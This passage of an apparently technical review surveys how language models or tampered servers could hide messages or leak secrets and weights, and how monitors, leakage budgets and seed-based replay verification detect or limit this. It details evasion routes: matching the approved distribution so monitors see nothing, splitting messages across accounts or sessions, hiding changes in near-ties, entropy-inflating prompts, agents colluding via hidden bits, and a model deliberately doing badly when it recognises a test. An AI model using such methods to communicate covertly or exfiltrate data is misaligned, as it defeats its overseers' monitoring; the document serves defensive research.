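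The alternative in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* is selection, in which the system draws several texts from the safe model and picks one. If it picks from eight, no text can become more than eight times as likely, so the cap is 3 bits per answer, however long the answer is. This is better than a cap that grows with every token, but the more capable model never runs. At ten answers per second, the cap still adds up to about 2.6 million bits a day.

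Cohen's replacement, differentially private training, avoids the problem for secrets in the training data because it limits the influence of any one item no matter how many queries users make. At ε = 5, which Cohen uses as an example, all the model's answers together can leak at most 7.2 bits about the content of one item, provided that the guarantee has no failure probability and no other item contains the same information. Differentially private training does not protect secrets that enter through the prompt.

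### Bounding what the reader learns

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose to bound how much forbidden information answers give about a harmful question, whatever the wording. They worry about a user who asks a series of acceptable questions and combines the answers. Their experiments found that this can extract dangerous knowledge despite filters on both questions and answers.

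The definition starts with a harmful question, a set of forbidden answers to it, and the reader's initial belief p(a) in each answer a. After the reader has seen a collection of outputs h, the belief becomes p(a|h). The leak is the average over h of

sum over forbidden answers a of p(a|h) · log₂ [p(a|h) / p(a)]

Weighting by the final belief distinguishes cases that have the same ratio. If the reader's belief in the one forbidden answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, that output contributes 2.85 bits. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the output contributes only 0.03 bits, because the reader still doesn't believe the answer. A rise in belief in a permitted answer contributes nothing.

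A system meets the criterion at level ε if the leak is at most ε for every choice of queries and every initial belief in a stated collection. Glukhov and colleagues prove that n answers leak at most nε plus a term for how strongly the answers depend on each other, given what the reader is trying to learn. That term is zero if the answers are independent in this sense. In the example with the two closing sentences, each answer leaks nothing and the extra term is the full four bits, so the total leak can grow faster than the number of answers.

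The proposed method meets the criterion by withholding answers at random. The system returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise an empty string, where t is ε divided by the largest leak any single answer could cause. If the worst answer would leak 10 bits, the system can return one answer in ten to hold the leak to 1 bit per answer, but only one in a thousand to hold it to 1 bit in total over 100 independent answers. Usefulness falls in the same proportion, including for honest users.

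Other methods might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to all of them. The information an honest user can gain is at most ε, plus whatever the answer reveals about permitted conclusions, plus the part of the user's question that knowing the answer to the harmful question would leave unresolved. Honest users therefore lose the most where legitimate and harmful questions overlap, as they do in much of chemistry and medicine.

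This criterion comes closer than a ceiling on wording to what an overseer of covert transmission wants. But it requires a list of harmful questions, the forbidden answers to each, and the beliefs of every reader who matters. An overseer can write these down for a patient's diagnosis, but nobody can for unknown secrets that a model may have absorbed in training. The beliefs must also include those of a reader who knows the sender's code. A perfectly hidden message doesn't change the beliefs of anyone who doesn't know the code, so the leak measured for those readers would be zero.

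Because the criterion limits an average, it permits rare complete disclosures, as a bound on relative entropy does. VALID's ceiling limits the worst case and doesn't require a list of secrets, but it also restricts harmless variation.

### Leaks in bits per second

Computer security engineers faced the same trade-off decades ago. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, accepted that some covert channels were too deeply built into shared computers to remove at a reasonable cost. Its guideline gave three figures:

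- It classed a channel above 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed.
- It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most environments.
- It asked for the ability to audit, wherever possible, any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

A service that gives ten answers per second and leaks one bit in each would leak 10 bits per second, ten times the acceptable rate. At 67 bits per answer, it would leak 670 bits per second, well into the "high" range. To meet the acceptable rate of 1 bit per second, it could leak at most 0.1 bits per answer.

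Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the government's National Computer Security Center, noted that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. In one of the guide's examples, the secret is a collection of 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak fewer than 20 images an hour, which Gligor considered negligible. In the other, the secret is a 64-bit key that stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

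Gligor's method, which divides the size of a secret by the time it has to stay secret, applies directly here. For a 128-bit key that the operator replaces every day, it gives a limit of 0.0015 bits per second, or 0.00015 bits per answer at ten answers per second. At that rate the whole key could leak by the end of the day, so a cautious overseer would set a lower limit. Neither VALID nor selection among several drafts comes close to meeting even the limit of 0.00015 bits per answer.

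### What a leakage budget would require

A leakage budget is a fixed limit on the total information about a secret that answers may leak. Once the limit is reached, the system stops answering or the operator replaces the secret. Enforcing the budget requires a certified bound on how much each answer leaks and a reliable count of the answers that fall under the same budget. The count is hard to get right because a secret can reach the receiver by many routes.

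A **per-conversation** budget is the easiest to keep, and it suits a secret that appears in only one conversation, such as a patient's number in the prompt. Suppose the conversation has 20 answers and the overseer wants to keep the chance of guessing a four-digit number below 1%. The budget is then 6.6 bits in total. VALID's ordinary cap exceeds this even at k = 0, because abstentions alone allow 20 bits.

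The overseer could do better by counting each answer's actual gap between L and G, which VALID already computes. If each answer gets only one attempt, the system could add up these gaps and end the conversation before the total exceeds K. The proof for a single text then covers the whole conversation, and the leak over n answers is at most K + log₂(n + 1) bits, where the second term accounts for what the stopping point can reveal. For 20 answers that term is 4.4 bits, which leaves 2.2 bits for K. At the medical guide's estimated average gap of 2.4 bits per token, an honest answer would use this up within one token.

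If the same secret is available in many conversations, a user can start a new one, so the budget has to cover all of a user's conversations. Colluding accounts can still combine their budgets. With 10 bits per account, 13 accounts can collect a 128-bit key by each asking for a different part. Checking identities makes extra accounts harder to get but doesn't stop real people from pooling what they receive. A receiver may not even need an account if other users post their answers in public. Gligor recommended adding up the rates of channels that run in parallel, which the 1985 criteria didn't require, and the rates of parallel accounts should be added up too.

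**Per deployment.** A secret in the weights can leak through any answer to anyone, so only a cap on total leakage across the entire deployment limits it. Keeping the total below 128 bits over a year's 315 million answers would require a cap of 0.0000004 bits per answer. Honest users would also use up this allowance, because the overseer has to count what each answer could have leaked. A hostile user could use it up on purpose to shut the service down.

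Collusion matters less if the overseer sets the budget for the secret itself and counts every answer the system produced with access to it, whoever received the answer. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) provides a suitable measure of leakage about one specified secret. The measure adds up over successive releases and later processing can't increase it, so accounts that pool their answers gain nothing beyond the total. However, the overseer must be able to specify the secret and know which answers the system produced with access to it. Such a budget suits passwords and encryption keys, which an operator can replace when the budget runs out. An operator can't replace a patient's diagnosis, so once its budget runs out, the system has to stop answering with access to that record.

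## Can a monitor find what the guarantee lets through?

A monitor that sees only text can catch a sender only if hiding messages changes how often some texts appear. If the sender matches the approved distribution exactly, the monitor can't detect the messages no matter how many texts it reads. If a careless sender leaves small deviations, they become easier to detect as the monitor reads more. A hidden message is useful only if it helps the receiver do something that other readers can't, so a monitor that can also test the suspected receiver can check for that advantage.

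### The best any test can do

Suppose half the texts in a batch come from an honest service and half from one that hides messages. The best possible test labels a share (1 + δ)/2 of them correctly, where δ is the total variation distance between the services. This is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two services' probabilities of producing a text in the set. When δ = 0, the test does no better than guessing at random.

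Relative entropy limits δ through a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, δ ≤ √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this to a monitor with a fixed rate of false alarms, α:

detection rate ≤ α + √(D/2)

With D = 0.005 nats, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest texts can catch at most 6% of those with hidden messages. On a service that gives ten answers per second, it would also raise 8,640 false alarms a day.

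Evidence accumulates because relative entropy adds over independent texts. A hundred texts at 0.005 nats each come to 0.5 nats, which raises the ceiling to 51%. At 400 texts the ceiling exceeds 100% and no longer protects the sender. If the monitor sees only 25 of the hundred texts, the ceiling falls to about 26%.

### The square-root law

For example, suppose a sender in the service with sixteen equally likely closing sentences has a flawed method that works only with sentences 0 to 7, so it hides three encrypted bits at a time. The sender uses this method in a fraction q of answers, selected with the shared key, and lets the service choose uniformly among all sixteen sentences in the rest. Sentences 0 to 7 then appear slightly too often, with probability (1 + q)/16 each, and the others appear with probability (1 − q)/16 each.

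For small q, the relative entropy is about q²/2 nats per answer, so halving q halves the hidden bits but cuts the evidence to a quarter. Over n answers, δ is at most about q√n/2, so a sender who wants to keep δ at or below 0.05 can set q to 0.1/√n. The sender then hides 3qn bits in total, which is 0.3√n.

| Answers | Share that carries a message | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 3 bits |
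| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 bits |

Under the square-root law of steganography, a sender needs a hundred times more traffic to hide ten times more information. At ten answers per second, this sender could hide about 280 bits in a day, enough for two encryption keys, but only twice as much in four days.

The law depends on several assumptions:

- The sender's method has a flaw that never goes away. A sender who used all sixteen sentences equally often could hide four bits in every answer, or about 3.5 million bits a day, and the monitor would have no evidence at all.
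- The monitor knows the normal frequencies. If it has to estimate them from m honest answers, it can't reliably detect a q much smaller than 1/√m. Detecting a share of 1 in 1,000 takes about a million honest answers for comparison.
- The answers are independent, and the monitor knows which ones belong together. If a sender spreads a message over many accounts and the monitor tests each account separately, the evidence never builds up.
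- An honest service sometimes produces the same texts. If it never did, a single appearance would expose the sender, and the safe total would not grow with traffic at all.

The hiding experiments showed that a language model running on a tampered server can match the approved distribution almost exactly, so the law mainly protects an overseer against less capable senders.

### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

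In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that data with no visible connection to a trait can still carry that trait from one language model to another. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
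2. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a "student", normally a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of a teacher model that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Cloud and colleagues also found that teachers trained to behave badly passed the bad behavior on to their students through filtered numbers.

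In one of the original controls, Cloud and colleagues tested whether particular numbers were responsible by shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's responses. This kept the same numbers but destroyed their order, and it sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models share their starting weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves it towards the other in general, including in ways unrelated to those outputs.

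Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary language by telling a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love a particular animal and then paraphrase sentences about other subjects as faithfully as possible. One model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and keyword filters removed anything related to the animal. A second model rechecked a sample and rejected about 2% of it. Students trained on paraphrases from the teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than control students, whose teacher had not been told to love any animal. The gain was 11 points for eagles, 3.6 for owls, which could have been chance, and less than 3 each for elephants and wolves.

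The preference was transmitted even through paraphrases of insults, which contained nothing for a meaning-based filter to catch. When the dolphin-loving teacher rewrote sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often than the control group.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Shared starting weights help transmission a great deal but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many student models on number lists under different settings and measured the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives that share and the typical gain among those students. All rows involve Pythia, a family of small open models, and the last pairs it with another family, OLMo.

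| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

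The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed such long training that the students became worse at language in general. The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full list of token probabilities instead of from sampled numbers. Those probabilities give the student much more information than any reader of finished text would have.

Tang and colleagues also got a different result from the shuffling control. They replaced each number in the training lists with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher used it. In Pythia, these artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so a monitor that counted how often each number appeared could have detected something. In OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36%.

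Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size and vanished when they trained the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the add-on is not essential. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions given to the student. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training.

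*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the signal is in a few "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Removing these from training mostly removes the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student trained on the teacher's output learns to reproduce the shift that the instruction caused in the teacher's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the link between owls and numbers largely to accidental quirks in the weights. It reports that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the effect much stronger.

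### Why this is not collusion

No model in these experiments was trying to send anything, and the teacher and student had no agreed code. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait, such as a different favourite colour, more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so a sender could hardly rely on this kind of transfer as a code.

Unlike the receiver in the prisoners' problem, the student does not read a message, and it acquires the trait only after somebody trains it on the data. The transmission rate is also very low. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Picking one animal out of sixteen conveys four bits, which a choice among the sixteen closing sentences can convey in a single answer.

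The experiments show that reading each text for forbidden content is not enough, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. But the information can often be recovered from the dataset as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a dataset of 10,000 number lists most probable under the teacher's base model. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of eight other search methods, one succeeded in 7 runs and the rest never did. Hu, Koyejo and Potts's method could also identify the animal from some datasets that had not changed the student.

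The measurements in Hu et al. also give a rough idea of how easy the signal is to detect. The average loss on the number lists was 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.516 with the model's standard instruction. Hu and colleagues show that, in theory, such a difference is the relative entropy between the two output distributions. If the losses are in nats per token, as is usual, the difference is about 0.15 bits per token. A monitor that knew both distributions would typically need about 40 tokens to reach odds of 70 to 1 in favor of the true instruction. VALID would probably let the lists through, since its medical threshold of 5.35 bits per token is about 35 times this difference.

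This search would not work on a perfectly encrypted message because, without the key, no other instruction explains the texts better than the standard distribution does.

### Does a hidden message make text more surprising?

A hidden message adds information to a text, so it might seem that the text must become more complex in a way that a monitor could measure. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tries to prove this. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a sender rewrites a text M₁ to carry a payload P while keeping its meaning, and the result is M₂. Shportko's theorem is

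K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a small correction. If a reader can recover both the original text and the payload from M₂, then M₂ must contain at least as much information as the two together.

The proof has a gap. Shportko counts two texts as having the same meaning if a short program can rebuild either one from some shared description, and then assumes that the description can be rebuilt from M₂, which does not follow from the definition. A description consisting of both texts would satisfy the definition, but it could not be rebuilt from M₂ alone, because M₂ does not reveal M₁. The theorem needs a separate assumption that the original text can be recovered.

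Shportko accepts that perfectly secure methods exist, and the theorem does not contradict them. In the sixteen-sentence example, the sender uses the encrypted message in place of a random draw to choose a sentence, and never rewrites an original text. Specifying the chosen sentence takes four bits in either case. The theorem also assumes that a fixed program can extract the payload from the text alone, whereas the receiver in the example needs a secret key.

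No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko substituted perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The test used Binoculars, a score developed to detect machine-written text, which adjusts a text's perplexity using a second model. Shportko had a language model rewrite sentences so that each one suggested one of eight colours, which encodes three bits. The 300 resulting texts scored an average of 1.65, compared with 1.34 for paraphrases of the same texts. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

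Perplexity would still make a poor alarm. The score was lower for the paraphrase in 63% of pairs, so a monitor that picked the higher-scoring version would be right only 63% of the time, and a real monitor would not have both versions to compare. Shportko gives no false-alarm rate, and the comparison texts were paraphrases rather than untouched originals. Over half of the paraphrased sentences still suggested the right colour, so the test compared texts with more hidden information to texts with less, and paraphrasing may have changed the score for other reasons. A sender who matches the approved distribution produces surprising and unsurprising texts in exactly the normal proportions, so perplexity cannot distinguish them from ordinary texts.

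### Comparing two readers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose testing what a message is good for. The overseer gives the same task to the suspected receiver and to a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. Each does the task with and without the message. The "steganographic gap" is

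gap = (receiver's best score with the message − without it) − (trusted reader's best score with the message − without it)

Suppose the receiver, who has the key, and the trusted reader each try to name a patient's diagnosis from sixteen equally likely ones. Without the health service's answer, each is right 6% of the time. With it, the receiver is right every time, while the trusted reader is still right 6% of the time. The gap is 94 percentage points, even though the relative entropy is zero. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain, which is also 94 points, gives a normalised gap of 1, because the answer doesn't help the trusted reader at all.

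In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track coin tosses using code words for heads and tails. When the receiver used four code words and the trusted reader knew none, the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the trusted reader knew two of them. It also shrank when the trusted reader had more time to think, because the reader sometimes worked out the code.

The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in solutions to mathematics problems but left the numbers unchanged. Trusted readers could still find the answers, so the gap was close to zero. When the task was to spot certain phrases in the same scrambled text, the gap was large.

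A harder test used summaries of loan applications. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality decided every outcome, and financial details alone predicted only about 70% of them. The summaries never mentioned nationality but signalled it in one of six ways, from the capitalisation of headings to a favourable or unfavourable slant on the facts. The trained receiver predicted every outcome correctly, while the trusted reader predicted between 48% and 74%, which gave gaps of 27 to 52 points.

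About a third of the 52-point gap was a false signal caused by an unfamiliar format. The trusted reader scored only 48% on summaries with capitalised headings, but 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style. A receiver that is better at the task can also produce a gap when there is no hidden message, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several trusted readers of different ability.

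### What the gap can miss

Anwar and colleagues prove two limits on their measure. Both proofs use an encrypted message that the trusted reader can't decode.

In the first, the message is useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the hidden bit tells the receiver whether a test result is the same as or the opposite of a coin toss that will be published tomorrow. The bit gives the receiver no advantage today, so the gap is zero, but it reveals the result once the toss is published. An overseer's test therefore has to include everything the receiver might know when it uses the message.

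The second limit is that, for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message helps with none of them but does help with a task not on the list. For example, an overseer who tests only for diagnoses would miss a message containing a bank PIN. Adding tasks can reduce the number of missed messages, but not to zero.

The method also needs access to the receiver. An overseer can replay a message to a suspected AI model in a controlled setting, but not to an unknown human accomplice. A model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly, and a receiver that waits before acting would show no effect during the test. For a known secret, an overseer could plant test values and train a decoder to recover them, as Fairoze and colleagues did with numbers in the context. That can uncover accidental leaks and simple codes, but a decoder without the key can't read a properly encrypted message.

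### Watching a population of agents

Collusion may be easier to see across a group than in any single conversation. Ghanem considers agents that belong to different organisations and interact on shared systems, such as a marketplace where suppliers' agents bid for contracts. Four suppliers need only two hidden bits per round to agree in secret who should win. The marketplace operator can't inspect the suppliers' models, but can see the agents' messages, actions and timing.

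Ghanem's proposed detector combines several signs. It checks whether an agent's wording predicts who wins and whether the results change when the agents' identities are shuffled. It also looks for unusual word frequencies, timing and use of software tools. In the planned tests, a simulated opponent keeps changing its code to avoid whatever the detector has learned.

Encryption would defeat the first of these signs, since nobody without the secret key could predict the winner from the wording. The bids might still expose the group, because the suppliers gain only if prices stay above the level honest competition would produce. Ghanem expects detection to fail below some rate of hidden communication and to work above it. For senders who can match normal text exactly, that rate could be as high as the entropy of their messages. Splitting a message across several sessions would also weaken any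 detector that starts afresh with each one.

The detection rates in Ghanem's tables are illustrative placeholders, so nobody yet knows how well the detector works. Its false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% are targets, which the operator would meet by setting the alarm threshold on groups known to be honest. The 0.1% target requires about a thousand such groups. Even if the detector meets these targets, most alarms could be false if collusion is rare. If 10 of 10,000 groups collude, a detector that caught all 10 would also flag about 10 honest groups at the 0.1% rate and about 100 at the 1% rate.

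## Does taking random choices away from the sender close the channel?

Taking random choices away from the sender closes most of the channel for a tampered server, but it does not stop a model whose own weights produce the hidden message. If a trusted party supplies the random numbers, an honest server has almost no freedom over which token comes next, and a second computer can repeat the calculation to check. Rounding differences between computers still leave room for a small leak. In tests, the leak was too small to steal a large model quickly but large enough to send passwords and encryption keys.

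### Checking an answer against its seed

Suppose a trusted party draws the number 9 for the health service with sixteen closing sentences. The answer must then end with sentence 9. If the server sends sentence 13 instead, anyone who knows the draw can detect the substitution, although both sentences are equally normal. Once the draw is known, the correct sentence has no entropy, so the entropy ceiling on hidden bits is zero.

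Rinberg and colleagues apply this idea to a server that an attacker fully controls:

1. A trusted gateway logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model.
3. A security team investigates answers that differ too much from the replay.

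The verification server runs the logged prompt and answer through the model in one pass, which gives the token probabilities at every position. It then uses the seed to work out which token should have come next at each one. This is roughly 3 to 10 times faster than generating text. The server doesn't generate a new answer because a single different token would change the rest of the text.

Checking only a random selection of answers reduces the work further. If 1% of answers carry a hidden message, a selection of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The server must not be able to predict the selection, or it would hide its messages in the other answers.

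### Which tokens the verifier has to accept

The verifier can't demand an exact match, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Rounding can make (a + b) + c differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens still matched when the provider and the verifier used the same seed. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three candidates for it.

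In the example with four candidate words, the stretch for "the" ends at 0.77, where the one for "your" begins. If the random number is 0.7699, a tiny change in the probabilities can move that boundary below 0.7699 and turn "the" into "your", so the verifier has to accept both words.

Rinberg and colleagues give each token a fixed-seed likelihood, an estimate of the probability that ordinary rounding noise would have produced that token from that seed. For this sampling method, they centre a bell curve on the random number and measure how much of its area lies over the token's stretch. With a random number of 0.765 and an exaggerated standard deviation of 0.01, "the" scores 0.69, "your" scores 0.31 and the other two words score practically zero. The verifier accepts every token that scores above a chosen threshold.

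The limit on the leak comes from counting the answers that would pass. Write |A_t| for the number of tokens the verifier accepts at position t. If these numbers don't depend on earlier choices, the server can choose among |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |A_N| answers. Maximal leakage adds up each answer's highest probability under any secret, and no probability exceeds 1. Therefore

leak ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|A_N|

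A position with one accepted token adds nothing to the possible leak, and a position with two adds one bit. A 100-token answer can therefore leak at most 2 bits if two positions have two accepted tokens and the rest have one.

The formula applies only if the secret does not affect which tokens the verifier accepts. This is true when a tampered server hides data in its answers, but not when the model itself acts on the secret.

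### A sender who searches for open positions

In practice, each token changes what can follow, so a sender can look for a path through the text with more open positions than usual. Theorem 5.3 in the paper by Rinberg and colleagues limits the gain from searching. If a share p of positions is open and each open position accepts q tokens, then with high probability

leak per token ≤ (p + ε) × log₂ q

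where ε is a margin for luck and searching. The theorem requires the random number for each token to depend on the text so far, through a hash function (which turns any input into a random-looking number) with a key that the sender doesn't know. The sender must also be unable to obtain many more of these numbers than the answer has tokens. An operator could enforce this by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed, which leaves little time to search.

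With p = 0.02 and q = 2, a 500-token answer has ten open positions on average, so it can leak about 10 bits. By the inequality in the proof, a sender who can obtain 500 random numbers has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an answer with more than 30 open positions. A margin of ε = 0.04 is therefore enough to limit the leak to 30 bits.

Theorem 5.2 makes stricter assumptions. The receiver doesn't know the seed, and the sender gets the random number for the next token only after committing to the current one. These assumptions should lower the limit, but for the same p and q, its formula gives about 0.86 bits per token, over forty times the 0.02 bits that Theorem 5.3 gives before its margin.

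The formula wrongly counts every forced token as an error. A forced token would match the sender's intended bit about half the time by chance, so the error rate is 49%, not 98%. If 98% of bits arrived wrong, the receiver could flip them all and read the message almost perfectly. At a 49% error rate, the channel's capacity is only about 0.0003 bits per token. This correction applies to a simplified channel with two possible symbols, but it suggests that hiding the seed from the receiver and future draws from the sender would help a great deal.

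### What the 200-fold slowdown means

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, allowing up to 500 tokens per answer. In the main test, they classed a token that failed the likelihood check as "suspicious" if it was among the model's eight or so highest-ranked tokens and as "dangerous" otherwise. They assumed a suspicious token could leak 3 bits and a dangerous token could leak as many bits as it takes to pick one token from the whole vocabulary.

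For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the information a sender could extract fell below 0.5% of the maximum, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model takes more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, and the discussion of the results describes the rate only as minimal. The plots show the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. At 1%, the verifier would flag an average of five honest tokens in every 500-token answer, compared with one in every twenty such answers at 0.01%.

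The maximum in this comparison is about 17 bits per token, which a sender could reach only by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary and producing gibberish. A limit of 0.5% of that maximum is about 0.086 bits per token. Pang and Bai hid 0.67 bits per token in Llama 3's readable chat answers and 1.60 in Qwen2's, so the limit would slow a sender who writes normal text by only about 8 to 19 times, although the models and settings differed.

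At 0.086 bits per token, a 100-token answer can leak 8.6 bits. A service that gives ten such answers per second would need about 47 years to leak the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with six years at Llama 3's rate. But leaking a 128-bit key would take only 15 answers, or 1.5 seconds.

The limit also depends on the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) repeated the test on six models. With ordinary prompts, the slowdown was a factor of 146 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 186 to 254 for the others. Prompts designed to make the output less predictable reduced it to a factor of 60 to 118. Kezins recommends adjusting the verifier's tolerance to the entropy at each position instead of setting it once based on ordinary traffic.

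### Slow leaks and false alarms

An operator also has to decide how much deviation should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured mismatches on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens in honest answers from four models. Between 41% and 87% of those answers contained at least one mismatch.

Rinberg and colleagues didn't specify when to raise an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried a simple rule that raises one at the first dangerous token. Across 250 answers, the rule flagged nearly every honest server. It also missed every sender who didn't know the seed, because those senders used only highly ranked tokens.

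Their own method accumulates evidence over many answers. It concentrates on mismatches at positions that were not close to a tie, since rounding rarely causes those. From honest traffic, it estimates an upper limit r on the share of answers with such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − r)

where A is 1 if the answer has such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a weight based on earlier answers. With r = 0.1 and λ = 2, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of honest answers have a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then says that the evidence has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. An equal allowance for errors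 in estimating r brings the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

The method caught senders who didn't know the seed in every simulated run, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Senders who knew the seed could restrict their changes to near-ties, and how reliably the method caught them varied by model. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the alarm always went off within 250 answers at a leak of 0.026 bits per token. On the 30-billion-parameter model, whose honest mismatches are more frequent and less confined to near-ties, the alarm never went off even at 0.030 bits per token. Over 250 answers, that leak totals about 2,100 bits, enough for 16 encryption keys.

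The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the server software stay the same as when the operator collected the honest traffic.

### Making the replay exact

If the replay matched exactly, the verifier would accept only one token at each position, and the limit would fall to zero. Several groups are working on bit-for-bit replay, mostly for reasons unrelated to hidden messages.

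Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote processor routines whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but their first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates the loss at about 20% and notes that the developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for similar routines in its V4 model.

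*LLM-42* (2026) argues that such routines are too restrictive because they stop the processor from adapting to its workload. Its method generates text at full speed and, only for requests that need reproducible results, checks the text afterwards and redoes any part that fails. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) fixes the order in which the processor adds partial sums, so the result is the same on different types of chip and for batches of 1 to 64 requests. *Vosti* (2026) warns that exact routines are not enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results also affects the numbers those routines receive.

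Cankaya found that unmodified software may already be exact enough. Two widely used inference programs gave bit-identical results whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips were the same, except in some routines for compressed models, where parallel processes add their results in whatever order they finish. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the server would have to log one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier doesn't need the same hardware.

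A tampered server that sets its own batch sizes would still have a little control over its output, because changing the batch size can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. A trusted scheduler would have to set the batch size to prevent this.

Other ways of checking a model's calculations are less suitable for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed records of the model's internal activity, and could tell from two tokens that a provider was running a cheaper, less precise version of the model. But these records don't show how the server chose its tokens. A server could produce any text, run the real model on it and submit matching records.

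Cryptographic proofs can confirm a calculation without repeating it, but they are slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a partial proof for TinyLlama, a small model, took 277 seconds with a maximum context of eight tokens. It covered seven of the calculation's 47 segments. If a single segment among those open to random selection had been false, the chance of detecting it would have been 11%.

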